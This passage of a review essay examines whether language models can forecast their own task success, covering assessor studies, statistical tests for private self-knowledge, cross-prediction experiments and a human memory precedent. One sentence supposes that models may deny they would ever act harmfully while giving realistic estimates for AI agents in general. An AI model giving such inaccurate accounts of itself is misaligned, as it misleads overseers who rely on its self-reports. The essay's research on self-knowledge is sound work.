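Comparing this profile with the demands of a new task gives a rough forecast. The paper's later version in *Nature*, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek whose abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities, and the model answered 90.5% of that benchmark correctly. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH,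 a set of olympiad problems, demand levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3% of them correctly.

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each model directly on the 19 ratings. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They compared this method with a random forest trained on word embeddings and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the AUROC of each method, with the expected calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

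| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, assessors using the ratings ranked questions no better than the trained Llama model did, though their probabilities were more accurate. Once the questions had ratings, training an assessor took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, from which the assessors had seen no results. Assessors using word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing there, presumably because words associated with easy questions in the old benchmarks were associated with hard ones in the new.

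The mix of questions probably explains much of the large gap between the AUROC of 0.84 and the best result in *PredictaBoard*, since even word embeddings reached 0.81 on familiar tasks. Among the 20 benchmarks, GPT-4o answered 98.9% of questions correctly on Date Arithmetic and 27.2% on ChemLLMBench. Given equal numbers of questions from these two, a forecaster who predicted GPT-4o's average accuracy on the benchmark for every question would have an AUROC of about 0.88, despite being unable to separate any two questions from the same benchmark. The AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 for coding agents' self-forecasts came from a single benchmark, so comparing them with 0.84 would be unfair to the agents.

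Neither version of the paper tests the assessors against the models' own confidence. In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research and write that models' estimates of their own uncertainty are no better than external assessors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues likewise cite a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues, in which assessors outperformed the models' own confidence across more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, the larger collection that includes BIG-Bench Hard. Even if assessors are usually better, adding a model's own forecast could still improve their predictions if the two make different mistakes. These comparisons don't establish whether they do.

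### Forecasting scores from a description

An assessor needs past results, which a user with a new kind of task may not have. She could instead describe the task to a language model and ask how well another model would do. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested such forecasts on 2,290 pairs of a task description and a score, using scores that research papers had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A language model wrote the descriptions from the papers, including the task, the data and the scoring method but omitting the dataset's name and all results.

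The table shows how far the forecasts were from the actual scores on average, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Forecaster | Results from 2023–24 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tasks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's forecasts had about a third less error than giving every task the average score. Their error was still large, at about 15 points. If the true success rate is 35%, a typical forecast might be 20% or 50%. That is accurate enough to rule out a hopeless task but too rough for a close decision.

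Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each made 20 forecasts from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score, and GPT-5 did better on the same tasks. Park and colleagues treat this as exploratory because so few people took part.

GPT-5 was better at comparisons than at exact scores. When two parts of a benchmark differed only in their questions, it picked the easier part much more often than chance, and more reliably when the gap was large. Its forecasts also changed in sensible ways when the task changed. In all 50 examples where the researchers varied the number of possible answers, the forecast tended to fall as that number rose. The researchers didn't check whether real scores would have fallen by as much.

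Among the 100 largest prediction errors on tasks scored by accuracy, 34 came from predicting a score too close to that of random guessing. Another 32 came from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning. This underestimation would matter for agents, whose jobs can take hundreds of steps.

Some of the results may have been in GPT-5's training data. To limit this risk, Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web. The average error was 9.3 points for the 23 results on which its stated confidence was above 50%, so its confidence gave some indication of which forecasts were more accurate.

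GPT-5 was predicting the performance of older models whose strengths were already widely known. A forecaster would know much less about a newly released model, and Park and colleagues did not test this case.

### When the record comes from a neighbouring task

Most users have only some past results, from tasks that seem close to the one they care about. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* that even results from the same dataset can be a poor guide. They gave four language models rows from 31 tables on subjects such as health, finance and transport. The models had to predict one column from the others, such as whether a patient has diabetes, without solved examples. The researchers then hid other columns in turn to create 285 more tasks, for a total of 316.

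Each task's score is an AUROC, which here measures how well a model does the task itself (ranking patients by their risk of diabetes, say), not how well anyone forecasts its success. GPT-4o-mini's scores varied widely within tables. Many tables had one column that it predicted worse than chance and another on which it scored above 0.9. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in its scores and 13% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's. A hospital that found a model good at predicting one item in its patient records would therefore have learned little about how well the model would predict another.

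Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for any method. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each model's score by that of a conventional predictor trained on solved examples from the same table. Differences between tables explained 53% of the variation in the adjusted scores for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. The models seem to be better at some subjects than others, but whether a model succeeds at a user's task also depends on how hard the task is.

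Asking the models to predict their own performance didn't solve the problem. Each model forecast its AUROC and rated its skill, once from 1 to 5 and once from 0 to 1, based on a description of the table and the column to predict. The smaller models' answers had no relation to their actual performance. GPT-4o's had some, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are better at anticipating their own success. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four models and 31 tables.

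The most informative sign of a model's performance was how much its predictions varied from row to row. A model that gives almost every patient the same risk can't be separating the sick from the healthy. This spread explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the 31 tables and 27% of Llama's. For GPT-4o-mini, the tasks with the widest spread had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. Measuring the spread requires running the model but not knowing the correct answers, and it was a better guide to performance than the models' ratings of themselves.

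### New versions, new kinds of work and contaminated benchmarks

A track record describes the model that produced it. On the questions that Zhou and colleagues used, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and OpenAI's later model o1 was right 84% of the time. If a user switched from GPT-4o to o1 and relied on her old log, her first estimate of o1's accuracy on these questions would be 13 percentage points too low. The demand ratings would still apply because they describe the questions, but the new model has to answer the questions before anyone can work out its profile. Assessors trained on many models' results can reduce the number of answers needed.

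Test questions also become less useful as models improve, because the more of them a newer model answers correctly, the fewer failures an assessor has to learn from. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at the highest level, and the best models, which date from 2024, still got a good share of those right. The researchers therefore had to estimate these models' abilities by extending the curve beyond the data.

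Past results predict success less well on new kinds of task, and the drop is larger for some models than for others. The demand-based assessor's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to gaps in the training questions, which don't cover every combination of demands. They also left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, which excludes most of what coding agents do. There is little evidence on agents, though Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that users can't reliably anticipate a software engineering agent's failures.

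Contamination inflates a model's track record: if the training data included the test questions or very similar ones, the model can answer from memory. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.3% of a set of questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to contamination. A user who took that figure as a measure of reasoning would expect too much of the model on new problems. One of the 18 scales, atypicality, is meant to correct for this by rating how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks.

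However, the rating is based on how common a question looks, because an outsider usually can't search a model's training data. The model might have better information. Researchers have found signals in models' activations that mark which names the models can recall facts about. A similar signal for memorised questions would let a model identify when its past success came from memory, but none of these assessor studies tested whether models can use such a signal in a forecast.

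## How can private self-knowledge be told apart from base rates?

Outsiders can often predict a model's success without asking it, so an accurate self-forecast is not in itself evidence of private self-knowledge. Researchers test for such knowledge by checking whether an outsider's prediction improves when she adds the self-forecast to what she already knows. Their tests differ mainly in how much the outsider knows.

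### Adding the forecast to the outsider's information

Let *Y* be the outcome of a task (1 for success, 0 for failure), *X* everything the outsider uses to predict it, and *S* the self-forecast. What *S* adds is the conditional mutual information,

*I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *S*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outcome with a 50% chance has an entropy of 1 bit, one with an 80% chance has 0.72 bits, and a certain one has 0. If the forecast tells the outsider nothing new, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero.

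To estimate this quantity, researchers can fit two nested regressions, one that predicts *Y* from *X* alone and one that uses both *X* and *S*. The log-likelihood of each, log *L*₀ and log *L*₁, is the sum over all *N* tasks of the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. The gain from adding *S* is

2(log *L*₁ − log *L*₀) ≈ 2*N* · *I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*),

with the information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) establishes this link for time series, where *X* is the past of one series and *S* is the past of another, and *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) derives it for simple decision trees. If *S* is useless, the left-hand side follows a chi-squared distribution, which shows how large a gain could arise by chance. Researchers need this check, or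 a fresh set of tasks, because an extra input never makes a regression fit its own data worse.

Many studies instead report a partial correlation, which is the correlation between the parts of *S* and *Y* that *X* doesn't explain:

*r*(*Y*, *S* | *X*) = (*r*_YS − *r*_YX · *r*_SX) / √((1 − *r*_YX²)(1 − *r*_SX²)).

It is easy to compute, but it only detects straight-line relationships.

Suppose three models each attempt 500 easy tasks and solve 400, and attempt 500 hard tasks and solve 100. An outsider who knows only which group a task belongs to will forecast 80% or 20%, for an AUROC of 0.80. Before each task, the models say whether they expect to succeed:

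- Model A says yes to every easy task and no to every hard one.
- Model B says yes to 380 of the 400 easy tasks it will solve and 20 of the 100 it will fail. Among hard tasks, it says yes to 50 of the 100 it will solve and 40 of the 400 it will fail.
- Model C says yes to 70% of the tasks it will solve and 30% of those it will fail, in both groups.

| Model | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, easy tasks | AUROC, hard tasks | AUROC when combined with the outsider's forecast | Information added (bits per task) |
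|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Model A's forecasts add nothing to what the outsider already knew, because they don't vary among easy tasks or among hard ones. Model B's forecasts do add information. When it predicts success on an easy task, it succeeds 95% of the time, and when it predicts failure, it succeeds 20% of the time. For hard tasks, the figures are 56% and 12%. Its forecasts reduce the outsider's uncertainty from 0.72 bits per task to 0.50 and raise the log-likelihood from −500 to −343. Twice that gain is 314, and if the forecasts were useless, this figure would exceed 6 only about one time in 20. The partial correlation between Model B's forecasts and its results, controlling for difficulty, is 0.59. This correlation can't be calculated for Model A, because its forecasts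 don't vary within either group.

Model C's forecasts are worth asking for and Model A's are not, even though Model C has a lower AUROC than both Model A and the outsider. Whether a forecast adds information to a baseline is a separate question from whether it beats the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make this point about probes in *Conditional probing*. Researchers often subtract a baseline's accuracy from a probe's, which makes activations that encode only the exceptions to the baseline look worse than the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues instead fit one predictor to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the activations together, then compare the two.

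Shuffling a model's forecasts within each group is another way to separate Model A from Model B. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. Their mathematics questions come from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model could do well just by recognising the benchmark. To check for this, they shuffle the decisions within each benchmark and recompute the score. In the example above, shuffling within each group would leave Model A's AUROC at 0.80 but reduce Model B's from 0.87 to about 0.69.

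### A precedent from human memory

Psychologists have run a similar test on people. Someone who can't recall the capital of Chile may still feel that they would recognise it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested whether this feeling predicts a person's memory better than information about other people does.

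They had 168 undergraduates answer general-knowledge questions until each had failed to recall a set number of answers. The students then ranked the questions they had missed by how likely they were to recognise the answer. Most then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions, while others relearned the answers or identified them as they flashed briefly on a screen. The researchers compared each student's ranking with two rankings from an earlier survey, one based on how many people had recalled each answer and the other on the average feeling of knowing among people who hadn't.

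| Ranking | Correlation with the student's later performance | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

The right-hand column converts the correlations into the chance that, given two questions on which the student performed differently, the student did better on the one ranked higher.

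The students' feelings were less accurate than the base rate, but still added information to it. Nelson and colleagues picked out pairs of questions that were about equally hard for other people, where the student later recognised one answer and not the other. On these pairs, the student's feeling correlated at 0.34 with the result, while the small remaining differences in difficulty correlated at 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students resembled Model C. When a student's feeling was about the same for two questions, the questions' difficulty for other people still correlated at 0.28 with the result.

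When the students compared the same two questions again, they made the same choice 83% of the time, and most changes were between questions they had ranked next to each other, so inconsistency doesn't explain why they did worse than the base rate. Their feelings also matched other people's feelings (0.41) better than they matched their own later performance (0.28), so much of what they reported was a shared impression of which answers seem familiar. Nelson and colleagues left open whether combining the students' feelings with question difficulty would predict better than difficulty alone.

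A follow-up, *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), compared 106 people's predictions about themselves with those of observers, who had watched them try to recall the answers, and judges, who knew almost nothing about them. The people themselves predicted best, followed by the observers and then the judges. The observers' predictions were related to visible cues, such as how long the person took before giving up and how plausible their wrong answers were.

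The person's advantage over the observer may still come from information that the observer could have learned. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a student who remembers taking a geography course, which an observer could have found out. They use "privileged access" for any information that other people happen to lack, as distinct from information that other people necessarily lack, such as how a pain feels. An AI model's knowledge of its training data is comparable, because the company that trained the model can often search that data even when a user can't.

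### What the text already reveals

In the worked example, the outsider knew only whether each task was easy or hard. Model B's advantage might disappear if she read the tasks, because its forecasts may reflect only complications visible in some of the easy ones.

Researchers can check for such clues by training a simple classifier on the text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) does this for experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. The classifier gets only the embeddings of the input words, before the model has processed them. If it does as well as the model, the experiment hasn't shown that the model is reading its own activations. Another control scrambles the training labels of the probe that defines the task. The resulting probe's labels still depend on the model's activations but no longer correspond to any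 obvious meaning in the text, so the model can't succeed just by understanding the sentence.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a definition. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity from its internal states, but an observer who sees only its input and output text can't do so reliably. The paper's task is designed to meet this definition. The model tries to raise a score computed from its activations while writing the same sentence every time, so an observer can't tell from the text what is raising the score.

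But if a model always gives the same forecast for the same task, its forecast is a function of the task's text and adds no information to it, so *I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*) is exactly zero once *X* includes the full text. Hewitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty using an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful. They therefore measure usable information, meaning how much a particular family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. By this measure, what a self-forecast adds always depends on the outside predictor it is compared with. Finding that the forecast adds to a word-count regression is a much weaker result than finding that it adds to the best assessor anyone has built.

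Errors in the outsider's information can also make a model appear to have private self-knowledge that it lacks. Suppose the outsider mislabels 50 of the 500 easy tasks as hard and 50 of the hard tasks as easy. Model A's forecasts still depend only on each task's true difficulty group, but its AUROC within each labelled group rises from 0.50 to 0.64 because it judges difficulty more accurately than the outsider does.

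Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that such false findings can be common. In their simulations, a second measure often appeared to add information when it didn't, because the variable being controlled for was measured imperfectly. The error rate was highest, sometimes close to 100%, with large samples and moderately reliable measurements. A larger sample makes the error more likely because even a small leftover effect becomes statistically significant. This matters for studies that estimate a question's difficulty from one answer each by one or two other models.

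### Comparing a model with its peers

In cross-prediction, a second model forecasts the first model's results from the same information. In the standard version, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) credits to Binder and colleagues, researchers train the target model and a second model on identical data about the target. If the target has privileged access to itself, it should predict itself better than the second model does.

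But a second model that predicts the first model's performance may be a better or worse forecaster overall. If a strong model predicts a weak one better than the weak one predicts itself, the reason could be skill, and the weak model's private information could still improve the strong model's forecast. Running the comparison in both directions is more informative. If each model predicts itself better than the other predicts it, a difference in skill can't be the whole explanation.

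Researchers can also reverse the comparison and check whose results a model's forecasts fit best. Yang and colleagues do this with 722 coding problems and an unrelated model, OLMoE, sampling 32 solutions per problem from each model. They calculate the partial correlation between a model's decisions and its own success rate, controlling for OLMoE's, and then do the same for OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own. If the decisions reflected only general difficulty, the two correlations should be about equal, provided the two success rates measured that difficulty equally well. The test is limited by its use of a single comparison model. Two models from the same family may find the same problems hard for reasons that don't apply to OLMoE, and knowledge of that shared difficulty would be counted as self-knowledge.

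Cross-prediction can also miss private self-knowledge, because models succeed and fail on largely the same tasks. Suppose two models, P and Q, have matching results on 800 of 1,000 questions. A probe that reads Q's activations and perfectly detects Q's success would also predict P's results correctly on those 800 questions, without any information about P. Ashuach and colleagues therefore test probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions where the two models' results differ (here, the other 200). They still train the probes on all the questions, because P succeeds on the subset exactly when Q fails. A probe trained only on the subset could learn to predict P's results by detecting Q's success and reversing the answer.

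On the disagreement subset, Q's probe is wrong on all 200 questions, so a probe on P's activations that guessed at random would beat it. A gap between the two is therefore convincing only if P's probe also does clearly better than chance. Even then, the models' track records may explain the gap. If P's record shows that it is better at sport and Q's that it is better at chemistry, an outsider can guess which of them got a sports question right. A user also can't tell in advance which tasks two models will disagree on, so a probe's accuracy on the subset doesn't show how useful it would be in practice.

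Moran and Whiting compare the stated confidence of two models directly. For each question, they subtract one model's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the other's, and do the same with the models' results. They then correlate the two sets of differences using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A positive value means the more confident model tends to be the one that succeeds.

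Differences in two models' confidence can correlate with differences in their results without private self-knowledge if one model is stronger. Suppose both models rank 1,000 questions in the same order of difficulty. The stronger one solves the easiest 700 and the weaker one the easiest 400, and each predicts success on only the questions it solves. Their confidence and their results then differ on the same 300 questions, so the correlation is perfect. Yet each model has used only the shared ranking and its own average accuracy, which is in its track record. Moran and Whiting therefore repeat the analysis on pairs of models with similar accuracy. This leaves fewer pairs, and yes-or-no forecasts hide any smaller differences in confidence.

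They also compare the observed correlations with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffles every list separately, which shows the correlation that would arise from the models' average confidence and accuracy alone. The second keeps each model's confidence and result on a question together but mixes up which questions line up between models. This shows how high the correlation would be if each model judged itself just as well but shared no sense of difficulty with the others.

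### Changing the question or the model

Blandfort and Pawar use a simpler control. They ask a model how it would behave and then, with the same information, how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. If the answers about agents in general predict the model's behaviour just as well, its answers about itself show no sign of private self-knowledge. The same method would work for forecasts of success at a task.

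Changing whom the question is about can have other effects, however. Models may deny that they would ever do something harmful but give a realistic estimate for AI agents in general. Their forecasts about themselves would then be less accurate even if they had the relevant self-knowledge. Conversely, a model might answer a question about AI agents in general by considering what it would do itself, so both answers would draw on private self-knowledge. The wording may also matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about changes to their own computation, puts the outside observer's question in the third person. The paper avoids reading much into the observer's much lower score because the wording changed along with the observer.

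Another control is to give the model's record to an outside analyst. Blandfort and Pawar show a model its measured behaviour in some situations and ask it to predict the rest, then give a different model the same record and task. If the first model can connect its past results with something only it knows, it should predict better than the second. As with cross-prediction, the analyst may just be better at reading data, so Blandfort and Pawar also have each model predict from another model's record. A model with private self-knowledge should predict better from its own record than from another model's.

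Researchers can also change the model and collect new forecasts. Forecasts that depend on the model's current abilities should change with those abilities, while forecasts based on a fixed description it has learned of itself will still fit the old version. This problem arises whenever a model is trained to forecast, because the training can also change how well it performs the tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore measure each model's success again after training and compare its decisions with the new results. They also compare one model's decisions with another model's results, for example using decisions from an 8-billion-parameter model and results from one with 1.7 billion. If the larger model's decisions fit those results worse than the smaller model's own decisions do, the reason may only be that the larger model answers yes more often.

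A forecast that changes at the right time may still not reflect the model's abilities. Singh and colleagues point out this problem in experiments where researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether anything has interfered with them. A model that could only detect that its state was unusual would pass. They therefore add cases in which an odd prompt makes the model's state unusual but nobody has altered its activations. Similarly, a model that lowers its forecasts after any disturbance would seem to track its abilities whenever the disturbance was harmful. A better test would include changes that improve the model and changes that affect only some kinds of task.

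Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states as such. A simple rule that raises an alarm when some internal number passes a threshold could report interference accurately without representing states in this way. A user deciding whether to hand over a task doesn't need to settle this question, because she can use any forecast that adds to what she knows, however the model produced it.

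### How much there is to know

A weak correlation between a model's forecasts and its measured success rates could mean that the model has little self-knowledge or that researchers measured its performance too crudely. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a true success rate of 40% and half have one of 60%, and a researcher estimates each task's rate from ten attempts. A forecaster who knew every true rate would still have a correlation of only about 0.54 with the estimates. This maximum, called the noise ceiling, would rise to 0.90 with 100 attempts per task.

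Blandfort and Pawar estimate a ceiling for each model and each test by simulating repeated measurements. They leave out cases where the results are too noisy, or vary too little, to rank situations meaningfully. The ceiling is itself an estimate, and dividing a weak correlation by a low ceiling can make it look strong.

The ceiling is also needed to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar calculate

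model-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / *c*)²,

where *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. Suppose *r*_pool is 0.72 and *c* is 0.90. The other models then reach 80% of the highest possible correlation, which explains 64% of the reliable variation. The remaining 36% is specific to the model.

This formula gave the figure of about 4% for success across academic subjects. The formula ignores differences in overall level. A model that scores exactly 20 percentage points below its peers on every subject has a share of zero, even though predicting its scores from the peers' average would overestimate them by 20 points. Users can correct that error with the model's track record.

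### Which baseline is fair?

A model's track record doesn't include other models' results on a new task. The model's own forecast may predict its performance less accurately than those results do and still add a lot to its track record, which makes the forecast useful to anyone who has only the record. So Blandfort and Pawar use the other models' average to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour, and don't require a model's predictions about itself to beat that average.

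The human experiment had the same structure, with the number of other people who recalled an answer in place of other models' results on a task. That number was a hard baseline to beat. If Nelson and colleagues had only compared the students with it, they would have missed the information that the students' feelings added.

For a user, the fair baseline is the information she has when she makes the decision. That includes other models' results only if someone has already run those models on the task. Otherwise she would have to pay to run them herself, and it would usually be cheaper to let the agent try.

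A claim of private self-knowledge needs a stronger baseline, which should include other models' results where they exist. Even if a model's forecasts add predictive information to those results, this doesn't prove self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar call a positive partial correlation necessary but not sufficient, because the model may have noticed something in the question that this group of models missed but another group, or a careful human reader, might have noticed.

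*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a still higher standard. It defines introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes up, looks at the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever, they have reported a fact about their own body, but anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way.

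Song and colleagues apply this to a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature is high or low, and other models make the same judgment from the sentence. The first model's judgment would count as introspection only if it were more accurate than the others'.

Computation matters when judging self-forecasts because an outsider with enough of it can always run the model on the task and see whether it succeeds. A forecast could meet the standard by using much less computation than an attempt and being more accurate than any other method that uses the same amount. An agent that explores a project's files for several minutes before forecasting should be compared with an outside predictor given similar resources, while a one-word answer should be compared with a small classifier. Nobody can test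 every possible outside method, so a claim to have met the standard is provisional and would fail if someone built a more accurate predictor that needed no more computation.

The comparison can also be unfair to the model, because many studies show it only the text of a task, while the outside predictor learns from thousands of the model's past results. If the model predicts less accurately, the only reason may be that it lacked this record. Researchers can give the record to both, or combine the model's forecast with the outside predictor's and see whether accuracy improves.

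## Are models better than other models at forecasting their own success?

In two large comparisons, models forecast their own success about as well as other models forecast it. Any advantage was too small to matter to most users, though both tests could have missed a modest one. Reasoning models seemed to have an advantage on mathematics, but they solved the problems before giving their forecasts.

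### Two models trained to predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the cross-prediction test in both directions. They chose Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so training should affect them similarly. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and another model graded their answers against the correct ones. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 of Llama's graded questions, and separately on about 10,000 of Qwen's, to predict with a "yes" or "no" whether the named model would answer correctly. They used the probability the trained model gave to "yes" as its forecast, and tested the forecasts on about 3,500 other questions.

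In one version of the test the predictor also saw the answer, which favours the more knowledgeable model. Qwen can compare Llama's answer to a chemistry question with the one it would have given, but Llama often can't spot its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it. Only the version without the answer tests forecasting, because the predictor has to judge from the question alone whether the named model will get it right.

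| Model being predicted | Predictor | Correct forecasts, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Correct judgements, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

With the answer hidden, the two predictors are right almost equally often. But these percentages are not very informative, because Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. Predicting success on every question would have been at least as accurate as any of the four predictors.

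The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen was better than Llama at ranking Qwen's successes, and slightly better at ranking Llama's. Averaging over both models removes the difference in general skill and gives an AUROC of 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. For two pairs of smaller models, the same calculation gives self-prediction advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. All three differences favour self-prediction, but each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the differences could be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

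Training could in principle have hidden such information, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without that training. Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the success of all five models, including its own. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, had an AUROC of 0.59 when predicting its own success, while Qwen3-8B had 0.82 when predicting Gemma's. A user would have gotten better predictions from the strongest model than from the one doing the task.

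### One predictor trained on eight models' histories

If most of what a model can forecast about itself also applies to other models, then other models' records should help predict its success. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, itself included, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. They excluded all eight models' answers to the test questions from the training data, so the predictor couldn't rely on how another model had done on the same question.

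The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with its answers hidden, separate the effect of who predicts from the effect of what the predictor has seen:

| Predictor | Trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Its own results | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B's results | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | Eight models' results | 0.781 |

Replacing the model with an outsider changed almost nothing. Adding seven other models' results raised the AUROC by nearly 0.05.

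When predictors could see the answers, the one trained on all eight models' histories beat those trained on a single model's history for each of the eight models. The average AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.866, and the share of correct judgements rose by 2.2 percentage points. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better when it had also been trained on the other models' results, with an AUROC of 0.867 instead of 0.835.

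Much of what the predictor learned applied across models. It judged the answers of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model outside the original eight, better than a predictor trained on Phi's own results (AUROC 0.876 against 0.853). In a version given only the letter of the chosen answer, leaving out the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

Predictors did worse on new questions than on new models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA results cut the error to 0.031.

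For the user with a login bug, this suggests that other agents' results on similar bugs could improve her estimate more than the agent's own opinion would. But she would have far fewer than 10,000 results, and the study didn't include any agents.

### Twenty models' yes-or-no forecasts

Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training them to forecast first, which is how users usually ask for forecasts. They asked each model whether it could answer each question correctly, and the model gave a brief explanation and then a yes or no. The questions came from six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), LegalBench (contracts), MATH and the harder Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), and SciCode (scientific programming). Each benchmark supplied 421 to 1,000 questions.

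The researchers first wanted to know whether the models ranked the questions differently by difficulty. Counting how often the models agree is misleading, because some answer yes much more often than others. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of questions, and another answers yes to only half of those same questions and no to the rest. They disagree on 40% of all questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Yet they may rank the questions identically and differ only in how easy they must rate a question before answering yes.

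Factor analysis can recover such a shared ranking. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting counted the questions on which both said yes, both said no or only one said yes. They assumed that each model has a hidden score for each question and says yes when the score passes that model's threshold. They then calculated how strongly the two models' hidden scores would have to correlate to produce those counts. This is called the tetrachoric correlation, and it is 1 in the example above.

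Next, they put the correlations between all the models into a square table and found the scale that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. They then shuffled each model's answers across the questions 100 times and repeated the calculation to see how much variation a meaningless scale would account for.

One scale accounted for 55% of the variation in forecasts on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting take this to mean that the models share a sense of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. LegalBench fits this less well, because its first scale accounted for 36% and its second for 31%. The assumptions behind the hidden scores did not hold on mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

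Models can share a sense of which questions are difficult and still forecast well, since they also tend to succeed on the same questions. On SQuAD, a single difficulty scale accounted for 68% of the variation in their results. The forecasts would be good if the difficulty scale they shared matched the one in the results.

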